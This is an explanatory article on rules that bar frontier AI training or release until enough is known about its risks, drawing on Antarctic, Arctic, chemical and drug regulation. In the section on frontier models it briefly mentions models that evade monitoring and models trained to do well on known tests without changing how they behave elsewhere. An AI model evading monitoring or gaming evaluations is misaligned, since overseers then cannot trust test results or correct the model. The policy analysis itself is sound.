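# Rules that bar high-risk AI until enough is known about its risks

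## What it means to bar an activity until its risks are known

An information threshold is a legal condition that forbids an activity until there is enough information to judge its risks. Applied to artificial intelligence, it raises the question of whether a state may forbid a company to train or release a model because nobody yet knows enough about what the model can do. A state that acts on this ground claims only that nobody can yet tell whether the model is dangerous.

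The idea predates AI regulation. The *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988) would have forbidden mineral activities on the continent without "information adequate to enable informed judgments" about their possible impacts. In AI, the case for such a rule, and much of the case against it, starts from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. An information threshold lets a regulator act before the evidence is available, by barring the activity until it is.

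### Frontier models and three moments of risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about virology. The frontier moves, but a law still needs a threshold that decides which models it covers. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's single arithmetic steps) in training (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a writing group based in Beijing, defines the frontier by capability and sets no numerical threshold. A developer can estimate computing power before training begins. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but nobody can measure it until the model exists.

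Risk can arise at three stages. In training, the developer runs data through the model to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In internal use, the developer's staff and software agents work with the model before outsiders can. At release, the developer gives customers access through an interface or lets anyone download the weights, which it cannot then recall.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early licensing proposal, gives two reasons not to regulate release alone. A model may leak or be stolen before its release, and a developer may never offer a model broadly, instead using it to produce intellectual property that it distributes by other means. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pitched a draft bill to members of the US Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting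 by Politico, the draft also names development, deployment and internal use separately.

Heron is a hypothetical model that its developer plans to train with ten times the computing power used for its previous model. The previous model could find flaws in software with an expert's help but was poor at planning laboratory work. Nobody knows whether Heron will be able to break into networks unaided or guide a novice through making a pathogen.

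### The rule in four parts

An information threshold is a rule that forbids activity A until body B finds that information I meets standard S. For Heron, the law might forbid release (A) until a national AI institute (B) finds that tests of its hacking and biological abilities (I) are adequate for judging what harm a release could do (S). The drafter must choose all four parts, and a poor choice of any one can make the rule fail.

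If a rule bars training, most of the evidence one would want does not exist yet, because it comes from testing the trained model. A law that forbids training a model until someone has tested it is therefore a ban, even if its drafters didn't intend one. To avoid this, the drafters would have to accept forecasts and results from smaller models as evidence, or allow developers to train the model partway. If a rule bars only release, the evidence can exist, but the developer could run the model inside the company for a year, with agents writing the company's code, and the rule would not apply.

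The choice of B matters just as much. If a developer certifies its own information, the statute's prohibition amounts to a promise by the developer. A public institute is more independent, provided it has the staff and access to investigate properly. If a committee of states decides by consensus, one government could hold Heron back for unrelated reasons.

If a rule requires information about only three known hazards, a model can be approved without anyone having looked for a fourth. Requiring information about "all possible effects" would make approval impossible, because nobody can anticipate every scenario in which an AI system could cause harm, as Scholefield and colleagues point out.

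The rule's effect also depends on S, the adequacy standard. If S is low enough, any test report will meet it, but if S requires certainty, the rule again becomes a permanent ban. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has stated that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. A law that required such certification would therefore keep Heron off the market indefinitely, while one that required enough information to make an informed judgment could allow it onto the market even if the evidence left real doubt.

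B's finding is about whether enough is known about a model's risks, not whether the model is safe. If the institute's tests show conclusively that Heron can teach a novice to make a pathogen, the developer has met the threshold, and a different rule is needed to forbid the release.

### Neighbouring rules

Several kinds of rule resemble an information threshold. They differ in how they would treat Heron's release before anyone has tested the model and after thorough tests have shown that it is dangerous.

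| Rule | Nobody has tested Heron | Thorough tests show that Heron is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Information threshold | The developer must wait | This rule no longer stands in the way |
| Safety condition | The developer must wait | The developer must wait |
| Permanent ban | The developer may never release it | The developer may never release it |
| Time-limited moratorium | The developer must wait for the date | The developer must wait for the date, and may then release it |
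| Ordinary licence | The developer must wait for the licence, which may or may not require these tests | The outcome depends on the licence's conditions |
| Disclosure duty | The developer may release it after publishing what it knows | The developer may release it after publishing the results |
| Halting power | The developer may release it | The authority may stop it |

A safety condition forbids an activity until someone judges that it would not cause specified harm. An information threshold rules out that favourable judgment until there is enough information to base it on. Without the threshold, an optimistic official facing a close launch date might judge Heron harmless on little or no information. The Antarctic convention has both conditions, in separate paragraphs.

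The word "until" in a text does not show whether a ban ends when the risks are understood or when they can be controlled. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others for a framework convention on AI, which would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" line until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. This is a safety condition, so even a perfect understanding of a system's dangers would not lift the ban without a way to control them. Another proposal in the same review, by Tolga Bilge, would forbid all development above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, whatever the evidence about risk or safety.

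A moratorium ends on a set date, even if researchers have not used the time to study the risks. If a six-month moratorium passes without a single test, the developer may release Heron anyway.

An ordinary licence is the hardest rule to distinguish from a bar that lasts until the risks are known. Under the scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a developer would obtain and keep a deployment licence by demonstrating compliance with specified safety standards. Somebody must therefore know which standards to specify. If officials wrote them for the previous generation of models, Heron could meet every one without anyone examining its new abilities. A licensing law could also let regulators refuse a licence when too little is known about the risks. Approval regulation, which *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes for frontier AI, requires a developer to get a regulator's approval at set checkpoints, and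 would be a natural place for such a rule.

A disclosure duty is much weaker than a bar, because the developer can comply by publishing a statement that it has not tested Heron for biological risk, and then release Heron the same day.

A halting power leaves an activity allowed unless the authority finds a reason to intervene. Under Anthropic's draft, as CNA reports it, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If Heron were untested, the department would have no evidence of such a risk to show the judge. Other American proposals from 2026 also depend on finding danger first. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a power for the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown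 in certain emergencies. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft that likewise targets unsafe models rather than unexamined ones.

States can also stop a model under laws that have little to do with any of this. Anthropic said that US export controls halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and it restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

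### The default and the burden of proof

The default is what the law allows while the information is missing, and the burden of proof falls on whoever must produce evidence to change that. An information threshold prohibits the activity by default and usually places the burden on the developer, while a halting power permits the activity by default and places the burden on the state. A law could also combine them differently. For example, it could forbid Heron's release but assign all the testing to a public laboratory, and the developer would then depend on a laboratory that has no particular reason to work quickly.

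Suppose one country halts a model only if the probability of serious harm is above 80%, and another admits a model only if the probability is below 5%. Both would stop a model at 95% and allow one at 1%. Between 5% and 80%, the first country allows a model by default and the second bars it. An untested model will nearly always fall in that range. If the best available estimate for Heron is "perhaps 20%", the developer may release it in the first country but not in the second, on the same evidence.

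An information threshold bars a model when too little is known about its risk, whether the estimated risk is high or low. Suppose two models each have an estimated risk of 20%, one based on months of experiments and the other on a guess by a panel that had to give a number. A safety condition that caps risk at 5% would bar both, but an information threshold would bar only the second.

The burden of proof also affects how much a test result matters. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues review, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a non-expert build a weapon. If Heron answers such questions well, the result is too weak to stop its release when the state must prove danger. It is enough to delay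 the release when the developer must prove safety, because the developer can no longer use its easiest argument, that the model failed the test. Righetti assumes that the state will have to prove danger, and therefore wants harder tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as firms in other high-risk sectors do. They concede that developers cannot currently meet the ideal version of this demand, which is to show how a system reaches its conclusions.

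AI practice mostly follows the permissive default, under which a deployment counts as valid until something goes wrong. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts this with DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, under which someone must actively argue that an approval is still valid. The paper recommends the aviation default for high-stakes systems. The analogy is only partly convincing, because engineers can list what an aviation tool should do, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model.

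The usual reason for placing the burden on developers is that they know more about their models than regulators do. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning behind a family of proposals, including those that require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Placing the burden on developers also gives them a reason to investigate risks. If release is allowed by default, a company that never tests Heron for biological risk has no bad results to disclose, and the state has no grounds to intervene. Under a default ban, the company could not launch Heron without doing those tests. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, makes this argument about chemicals, saying that firms that bear the burden know they must research the risks of what they sell.

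The strong precautionary principle that Sachs defends is related to the information threshold, and readers often encounter the two together. Precautionary principles call for measures against harm even when it is uncertain that the harm will occur. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of what they are meant to prevent, since regulators often disregarded possible harm because it had not been scientifically proven, and the proof often came too late. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, no definition is universally accepted, but several formulations include a "reverse burden of proof".

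Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) attacks the strong form of the principle, which requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. An information threshold is open to some of the same criticism, but it requires less, since adequate knowledge is enough to satisfy it. Stewart's *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty* (2002) calls the strong principle conceptually unsound and denies that uncertainty as such justifies precaution. But Stewart still wants regulators to consider the value of getting more information before they let a risky activity proceed. So one can reject the strong principle and still think that Heron's developer should run the tests first.

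### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A national legislature can impose an information threshold by passing a statute. States that want a common threshold need a treaty, which does not bind them as soon as governments announce it. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* distinguishes signature, ratification and entry into force. When a treaty requires ratification, a state that signs has not yet consented to be bound. It has expressed its willingness to continue, and it must refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents by ratifying, and the interval before ratification gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary legislation. The treaty begins to bind the states that have consented when it enters into force. Multilateral treaties commonly require a fixed number of states to consent first,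 and some require that particular states be among them.

Suppose governments sign a treaty that forbids the release of models like Heron until adequate information exists, and that enters into force only if both the United States and China ratify it. If either never does, the prohibition applies nowhere. The developer may then release Heron unless some national law forbids it, because existing law still applies and permits release by default. Something similar happened to the Antarctic convention. A list of participating states as of March 2007, from the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, gives signature dates for nineteen countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, but no ratification dates.

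## How the Antarctic minerals and Arctic fisheries treaties wrote the rule

The Antarctic convention never took effect, but the states that negotiated it worked out in detail how such a bar would operate, including who votes and by what majority. The *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (CRAMRA) divides work on fossil fuels, metals and other minerals into three stages. Prospecting is the search for promising areas, using surveys, sampling and drilling that normally goes no deeper than 25 metres. Exploration is drilling into a particular deposit to find out how big it is and whether extraction would be feasible. Development is the extraction itself, including pilot projects.

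### The tests in Article 4

Article 4(1) sets the information threshold. It requires officials to base their decisions on adequate information about possible impacts, and it provides that "no such activities shall take place unless this information is available". Without that ban, the paragraph would only be a rule of procedure, and a careless official could still let drilling start. The information must be available for the decisions "relevant to those activities", so the amount required presumably depends on the decision, with less needed to consider opening a stretch of coast than to approve a well.

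Article 4(2) is a safety condition. Before any activity starts, someone must judge, from an assessment of its possible impacts, that it would not cause any of five kinds of harm:

- significant adverse effects on air and water quality
- significant changes in the atmospheric, terrestrial or marine environment
- significant changes in the distribution, abundance or productivity of animal or plant populations
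- further jeopardy to endangered or threatened species
- damage, or a substantial risk of it, to places with special value for their wildlife, science, history, beauty or wilderness

Article 4(3) adds the same condition for significant effects on global or regional climate and weather. Article 4(4) requires that safe technology and procedures exist, along with the means to monitor the environment, change operations in response, and deal effectively with accidents. Article 4(5) requires officials to count cumulative impacts, so a well that would be harmless alone could still be refused if there were already nine others in the same bay.

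A project can pass one of these tests and fail another. If biologists know from twenty years of study that an oil well in a bay would destroy a penguin colony, the well meets the information threshold but fails the safety condition. A well on a rocky coast fails on accident response if the nearest ship able to contain a spill is three weeks away, even if good surveys show that normal drilling would do no serious harm. Article 4(1) also bars a well beside an ice shelf that nobody has surveyed. A panel of experts may think the well harmless, and may even be right, but they don't have enough information to judge.

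### An oil project under the Antarctic convention

An oil company that wants to drill off the Antarctic coast can't apply to the convention's institutions itself. It needs a sponsoring state that is a party to the convention. The company must exist under that state's law, have its managers working there, and be under its effective control.

The company starts with prospecting, and its sponsor must notify the Commission, the convention's main body of member states, at least nine months beforehand. The notice must include plans for accidents and an assessment of possible impacts. Article 37 requires no authorisation for prospecting, so the company may then begin. A Commission member with concerns can ask the sponsor for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the member can seek a Commission meeting, which requires a request from six members. The Commission can vote by a three-quarters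 majority to restrict prospecting, but only through measures that apply to all relevant operators.

This fits awkwardly with Article 4(1), since CRAMRA counts prospecting among the activities that must wait for adequate information. The sponsoring state would have decided for itself whether it had enough. Leniency is defensible here, because surveys and shallow samples usually do little damage and supply some of the evidence for later decisions. But the company may withhold commercially valuable data. The sponsor must release basic data within ten years, unless it certifies that they still have commercial value. Other governments might therefore have to judge the effects of drilling without seeing the company's best information about the rock.

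The company can go further only if the Commission opens an area for possible exploration and development of a particular resource. A state requests this and provides the exact boundaries, a description of the local environment, the likely scale and methods of the work, and a detailed assessment of its impacts. The Scientific, Technical and Environmental Advisory Committee then makes its own assessment. Article 26 lists eight matters for it to consider, beginning with "the adequacy of existing information to enable informed judgments to be made". The others include indirect and cumulative impacts, the environmental consequences of not proceeding, and the probabilities of accidents.

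Any party may appoint a member to this committee. Members must have suitable scientific, technical or environmental competence, but they represent governments. The committee's report must include all the views that members expressed, and the secretariat publishes it, so a government would have to ignore a warning about too little data in public. It could still do so, because the Commission need only take "full account" of the committee's views.

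A special meeting open to every party discusses the request, and then the Commission decides by consensus, which Article 22 defines as the absence of a formal objection. Most other matters of substance need three-quarters of the votes. If a member is going to object, the chair must consult the members and, if the objection remains, bring together those most directly interested to look for a compromise. Formally, the members have to agree that opening the area is consistent with the convention, including Article 4. A single member can therefore keep the area closed, whether it considers the data inadequate or is using the data as an excuse.

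If the Commission opens the area, a Regulatory Committee of ten states takes over. Four claim territory in Antarctica. The other six do not, although two of them assert a basis for a claim. The company's sponsoring state applies to this committee for an exploration permit, but only once a separate protocol on liability is in force for that state. The committee checks whether the application contains adequate information and may ask for more. It must also consult the Advisory Committee, which makes a new assessment for each application. The Regulatory Committee then draws up a Management Scheme, which sets the detailed terms on which the company may work, including safety specifications, monitoring, insurance and the permit's duration.

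The scheme needs a two-thirds majority that includes a simple majority of the four claimant states and a simple majority of the other six. If all ten vote, it needs at least seven votes, including at least three from the claimants and four from the others. Two claimants or three of the other states can therefore block a permit, but no state can do so alone. A Commission member that dislikes the result has a month to request a review. The Commission can review only whether the permit fits the decision that opened the area and the measures connected with it, and can at most ask the committee to reconsider.

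The exploration permit gives the company exclusive rights in its block. When the company wants to start extraction, its sponsor applies again with a new impact assessment, and the committee checks whether the information is adequate. It also considers whether the plans have changed and whether increased knowledge has revealed unforeseen impacts. If it sees no need to modify the scheme, it must issue the development permit "without delay". The states therefore make most of the difficult choices before anyone has drilled into the deposit, and the presumption favours the company by the time it reaches extraction, which is likely to be the most damaging stage.

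Article 51 of CRAMRA also obliges the committee to suspend exploration or development and change the scheme if the work has caused, or is about to cause, impacts beyond those judged acceptable. If no change would avoid the impacts, the committee must suspend the whole scheme or cancel it along with the permit. This provides a safeguard for cases in which the committee had adequate information but still misjudged the impacts.

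A state that thought the committee had approved a well on too little evidence could take the dispute to an arbitral tribunal, but the challenge would probably fail. Article 57(5) bars the tribunal from ruling on how an institution uses its discretionary powers and from substituting its own discretion. The tribunal could presumably rule that the committee had never obtained the Advisory Committee's advice, because obtaining it is a duty. The committee would have much more discretion in judging whether three seasons of surveys were enough. The tribunal could still order emergency measures to prevent serious environmental harm while a case was pending.

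### Fishing in the central Arctic Ocean

The rule in force that most closely resembles the Antarctic one covers fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. In a 2015 declaration, the five states around that ocean recognised that vessels from any country have the right to fish on the high seas, according to Dialogue Earth's *Landmark Arctic fisheries agreement enters into force*. They could not close those waters to other countries' fleets by themselves, so they brought in China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The resulting treaty dates from 2018 and took effect on 25 June 2021, according to Arctic Portal's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*. The Maritime Executive's *Nations Push Back the Timeline for Arctic Fishing Rules* (2024) reports that the treaty covers about 2.8 million square kilometres, where there is currently no commercial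 fishing.

Arctic Portal fairly summarises the treaty as a bar on commercial fishing until adequate scientific information is available, but the link to science is less direct in the official text, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*. A party may authorise its vessels to fish commercially only under conservation and management measures, which may come from a regional fisheries organisation or be interim measures adopted by the parties themselves. The bar therefore ends when such measures exist, and the scientific information is meant to determine whether the parties adopt them.

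Under Article 5, the parties meet at least every two years to review the research and consider whether the distribution, migration and abundance of fish would support a sustainable commercial fishery. They must also take account of precaution and possible harm to ecosystems. On that basis, they decide whether to start negotiating a new management organisation. Once negotiations have begun and the parties have agreed on ways to keep the stocks sustainable, they may adopt interim measures that allow some fishing. The Arctic question is specific enough for a marine biologist to turn into a survey plan, whereas CRAMRA requires enough information about "possible impacts" in general.

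This scheme has a gap. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission already has authority over part of the area, and the agreement accepts measures from existing as well as new organisations. Read literally, the agreement would let the commission open its part to fishing without the parties ever answering the question in Article 5.

The agreement also differs from CRAMRA in who produces the information. Under CRAMRA, the applicant's side prepares the impact assessments, and the Commission is supposed to encourage research. The Arctic parties took on the research themselves. Article 4 gave them two years from entry into force to set up a Joint Program of Scientific Research and Monitoring to find out whether the area has fish stocks that vessels could harvest sustainably and how fishing them would affect the ecosystem. The parties must share data under a common protocol and hold joint scientific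 meetings at least every two years. Without such a duty, perhaps nobody would do the research, and a bar meant to be temporary could last indefinitely.

Some of the evidence may have to come from fishing itself. The agreement defines exploratory fishing as fishing to assess whether a future commercial fishery would be sustainable and feasible, and it forbids this too until the parties have adopted rules for it. Those rules must limit its duration, scope and scale. A government may authorise exploratory fishing only on the basis of sound scientific research, after notifying the other parties and giving them a chance to comment. It must then monitor the fishing and report the results. In *Staying the course on precaution*, the conservation organisation WWF worries that exploratory fishing could become a "backdoor to commercial exploitation". Small catches for science look much like small catches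 for sale, so the limits on scale and the duty to report are important. The Arctic rule is stricter than the one in the Antarctic treaty, under which an oil company could have started prospecting on nine months' notice.

The parties decide matters of substance by consensus, so any one of them can keep the ocean closed while the agreement lasts. But the initial term is only 16 years, ending in June 2037. After that the agreement continues for five years at a time unless a party formally objects, so a single objection would end it even if scientists still knew almost nothing about the fish. Any party can also withdraw on six months' notice. *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium* (Calderwood and Ulmer, 2023) describes the agreement as a rare example of the precautionary principle in fisheries management, but its information threshold applies only while the agreement is in force. If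 the agreement lapsed, the parties would still have their duties under the general law of the sea, but the specific bar on fishing would be gone.

### What the Arctic parties had produced by 2026

The agreement gave the parties three years to write the rules for exploratory fishing, and they missed the deadline of 25 June 2024. The Maritime Executive reports that the parties adopted a plan for carrying out the research programme at their meeting that month. WWF had gone to the meeting arguing that it was better to miss the deadline than to adopt weak rules.

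A year later the rules were still full of bracketed text, which usually marks wording that negotiators have not agreed. The official report of the June 2025 meeting in Tromsø, the CAOFA Conference of the Parties' *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025), lists the disputed questions, including how the parties should review and approve fishing plans, what a vessel must do when it comes across a vulnerable ecosystem, and how boarding and inspection should work. The parties promised to try to adopt the rules by their next meeting. A working group met in Tokyo in February 2026 to look for consensus, according to the Inuit Circumpolar Council (2026), whose representatives took part in three of the national delegations. The fifth meeting of the parties was due to open in Brussels on 16 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *CAOFA* (2026). That month, in ArcticToday's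 *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China and the US working* (2026), David Balton, who had chaired the original negotiations, described the rules as still under development.

The research is progressing but still at an early stage. The Arctic Institute's *Charting New Waters* (2025) describes a mapping phase of two or three years to establish baseline conditions, followed by a monitoring phase to detect trends. The CAOFA Conference of the Parties report records that in 2025 the parties praised "very extensive progress" in carrying out the programme. It also shows that the scientists were still developing standard methods for collecting data and identifying which analyses they would need before they could give reliable advice. They had not agreed on how to define a vulnerable ecosystem in an area with little or no mapping. Their chair asked governments for more resources, saying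 the programme's success was highly dependent on them. The scientists met again in Hangzhou in March 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Our country first hosted the scientific coordination mechanism meeting* (2026). A symposium in Brussels on 15 June presented new findings about the ocean, according to a speaker's account in Bionytt's *Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement* (2026).

The best result so far may be that the parties have met every year since 2022. ArcticToday notes that Russian experts have taken part each time, which has not been true of the Arctic Council, the region's main forum. This is decent evidence that rival governments can maintain a bar and a research programme together, but much weaker evidence that such a bar would survive commercial pressure. The agreement's preamble records the parties' belief that commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable there in the near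 future, so nobody gave up an existing income, whereas the developer of a frontier model such as Heron would be giving up revenue from the first day. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *中央北極海無規制公海漁業防止協定* (2025) also lists securing fishing opportunities for Japan in the area among the reasons for joining.

### Geoengineering and a bar without binding force

States can also adopt the wording of an information threshold without binding themselves to it. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision on geoengineering, which they defined as technologies that deliberately reduce sunlight or increase the removal of carbon from the atmosphere on a large scale. The decision, which appears in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, applies while effective global regulation is lacking. Under it, governments should allow no geoengineering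 that may affect biodiversity until "an adequate scientific basis" exists to justify it and they have properly weighed the risks. The decision exempts small-scale research in a controlled setting if the need for specific data justifies it and its impacts are thoroughly assessed first.

This reads like a prohibition, but the opening line before it only "invites" governments to consider the guidance that follows. A 2008 decision on ocean fertilisation (adding nutrients to the sea to make plankton absorb carbon) used firmer language. It "requests" parties to ensure that such activities do not take place, as quoted by the campaign organisation ETC Group (2024).

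Suppose a company wants to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere next year. Under an Antarctic-style treaty, it would have to find a sponsoring state, submit an assessment and wait for a committee. The 2010 decision creates no permit and no body to rule on whether the scientific basis is adequate, so the company can go ahead unless a national law stops it. According to InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*, the Conference of the Parties noted in 2012 that the precautionary approach and customary international law would form "an incomplete basis for global regulation" of geoengineering. The Conference also invited governments to report what they had done about the guidance, and the secretariat sent requests in 2013 and 2015.

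By accepting weak wording, the parties got a decision quickly, without ratification, and with the support of all 193 of them. ETC Group (2010) concedes that the word "moratorium" does not appear in the formal text but says that the decision has "considerable political clout" because governments are "unanimously urging themselves" to prohibit geoengineering. "Urging" is too strong for a text that invites governments to consider guidance. Still, a government that approved a large project would be expected to explain why. The parties reaffirmed the decision in 2024, but they deleted a paragraph expressing concern about uncontrolled field experiments after Saudi Arabia alone objected, according to ETC Group (2024). One state could therefore stop the others from strengthening the text, even though it was not binding.

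### What "adequate" leaves open

None of these texts defines "adequate", which is not among the twenty terms defined in Article 1 of CRAMRA. The nearest thing to a definition is in Article 26, under which the Advisory Committee was to suggest criteria for the judgments about environmental harm and climate "for the purposes of Article 4(1)". This suggests that information is adequate when officials can use it to decide whether the project would cause the harms listed in Article 4. But the negotiators left the criteria to the committee, and it never met.

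Suppose scientists put the chance of a major spill at 1 in 1,000, but say it could be as low as 1 in 10,000 or as high as 1 in 50. One official might think this information adequate because it describes both the risk and the uncertainty. Another might want two more seasons of surveys to narrow the range. Article 4 gives them no way to settle the disagreement, because Article 4(2) requires a judgment that the activity "would not cause" significant harm without specifying a probability or what makes harm significant. They therefore can't work out how precise the estimate needs to be. If Article 4(2) required the chance of a major spill to be below 1 in 100, they could see that the range crosses that limit and that more surveys might change the answer.

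The geoengineering decision adds a further ambiguity, because it requires a scientific basis adequate to "justify" the activity. Conclusive evidence that a technique would wreck a coral reef would be enough for an informed judgment, but it would hardly justify going ahead. The drafters therefore included something close to a safety condition in the same phrase. The Arctic agreement is clearer about which facts matter, but it does not specify how sure scientists must be that a fishery would be sustainable.

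Because adequate information is not defined, the voting rules largely determine when the information is adequate. The Antarctic Commission can open an area only if no member objects. A permit in that area needs the support of seven of the ten committee members, including enough states from each group. A government that doubted the data could therefore keep a coast closed indefinitely. Once it agreed to open the coast, however, the other members could outvote it and permit a well on the basis of much the same data.

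## What counts as adequate information

Regulators of chemicals and medicines routinely have to decide whether they know enough about a product, and their statutes define "enough" more precisely than CRAMRA does. A statute can list the data a company must supply, leave the decision to an official's judgment, or set a standard of proof. Under each approach, a company can formally comply without anyone learning what the regulator needs to know.

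### A fixed list of data

REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, sets an information threshold in Article 5, headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a chemical must generally register it first by submitting a set list of data. This duty begins at one tonne a year per company, and the list gets longer at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

At one tonne, the company reports basic physical properties and the results of short tests, such as whether the chemical irritates skin, causes mutations in bacteria or harms water fleas. At 10 tonnes, it adds a 28-day study of repeated exposure in animals, a screening test for reproductive harm and a written safety assessment. At 100 tonnes, it adds a 90-day study and a study of harm to unborn offspring, and at 1,000 tonnes, further studies of reproduction and development. Tonnage is a crude guide to how many people will be exposed to a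 chemical, but a company can measure it and work out in advance which studies it will have to provide.

A registration can include every required item and still leave a chemical's risk unexamined. The European Chemicals Agency first checks only that nothing is missing. Under Article 20 of the EU's REACH regulation, this check "shall not include an assessment of the quality or the adequacy" of the data, and the company may start making or importing the chemical unless the agency objects within three weeks. The agency examines quality later, and only for some registrations. A company may also fill a gap with results for a similar chemical, which might behave differently in the body. At the two highest tonnage levels, it can register with a proposal for the long animal studies instead of their results, because the agency has to approve those studies first. The chemical may then be on sale for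 years before anyone has the results.

### An official's judgment

Under section 5 of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. Until 2016, the company could start when the review period ended unless the agency had acted. Congress then required the agency to make a finding on every new chemical before the company can start. If the agency misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding.

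If the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, manufacture may begin. If it finds the information "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation" of the chemical's effects, it must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical, to the extent necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. For example, the agency could let the company make the chemical in closed equipment, with workers in respirators, up to a volume at which the company must supply the results of a particular test. CRAMRA's Article 4(1) does not provide for this kind of limited permission.

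The standard is weak because it relies on the word "reasoned". The act sets no minimum package of tests for new chemicals, and a company has to hand over only what it has or can reasonably find out, which may include no toxicity studies at all. Officials then estimate the hazard from computer models and from chemicals with a similar structure. These estimates are sometimes good, but an official with a backlog can call a poorly supported one a reasoned evaluation, and outsiders have no list of required studies to check it against.

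### A standard of proof

Since 1962, companies have had to produce "substantial evidence" that a new medicine works before selling it in the United States. The statute defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect claimed for it. The definition sets the method and strength of the evidence but doesn't specify the particular experiments.

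The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally read the law as requiring two successful trials of a drug, because a single trial can succeed by luck. By the usual statistical convention, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two independent trials. In 1997 Congress let the agency accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

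The substantial evidence test covers effectiveness. For safety, the same section of the statute requires the agency to refuse a drug if the agency has "insufficient information" to determine whether the drug is safe, or if the company's tests fail to show that it is.

Good evidence can still be inadequate if it measures the wrong outcome. In the 1980s the FDA approved encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Many doctors expected them to prevent sudden death after a heart attack, since irregular heartbeats often precede it. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers then compared the drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 heart-attack survivors. On the drugs, 63 patients died, compared with 26 of a similar number on the placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but evidence of that effect was not enough to show whether patients would live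 longer.

### The same standards for a frontier model

For AI, the counterpart of the REACH list is a required set of tests. A law might forbid Heron's release until its developer has tested whether the model helps novices with laboratory work, whether it can break into a defended network, and whether it evades monitoring, and has submitted the results. Everyone would know what was required, but a list written in 2026 would cover only the hazards people had thought of by then. A developer that knows the tests can also train its model to do well on them without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

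Tonnage is a proxy for how much of a chemical people will encounter. For AI, use is a closer counterpart than training compute, which is a rough guide to what a model can do. Use could be measured by the number of customers or of agents working unattended. The list of required tests could grow with both compute and use. A model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could require more tests than one above 10<sup>25</sup>, and the developer of Heron could have to run a few tests before fifty employees used it and many more before 100 million customers did.

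A standard based on a regulator's finding would let officials respond to unexpected results. If Heron did something strange in its third week of testing, they could declare the information insufficient and ask for an experiment not listed in advance. They could also take a middle course, as in chemicals law, and let the developer offer Heron to twenty vetted security firms while the tests continued. This requires officials who can tell a good experiment from a bad one, and a developer with better-paid experts will usually be able to argue that the existing tests are enough.

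The third option is to require developers to argue that their systems are safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the view that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case presents that explanation in a form that a reviewer can challenge. Someone still has to set the standard of proof by deciding how convincing the case must be. The paper uses "safe enough" to mean only that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so if a law required safety cases without defining unacceptable risk, reviewers would have to settle that question, which is the hardest one, themselves.

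### The parts of a safety case and where it can fail

Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case usually has a scope, a top-level claim, an argument that breaks this claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each smaller claim. It should also state its assumptions, so that people know when it no longer applies.

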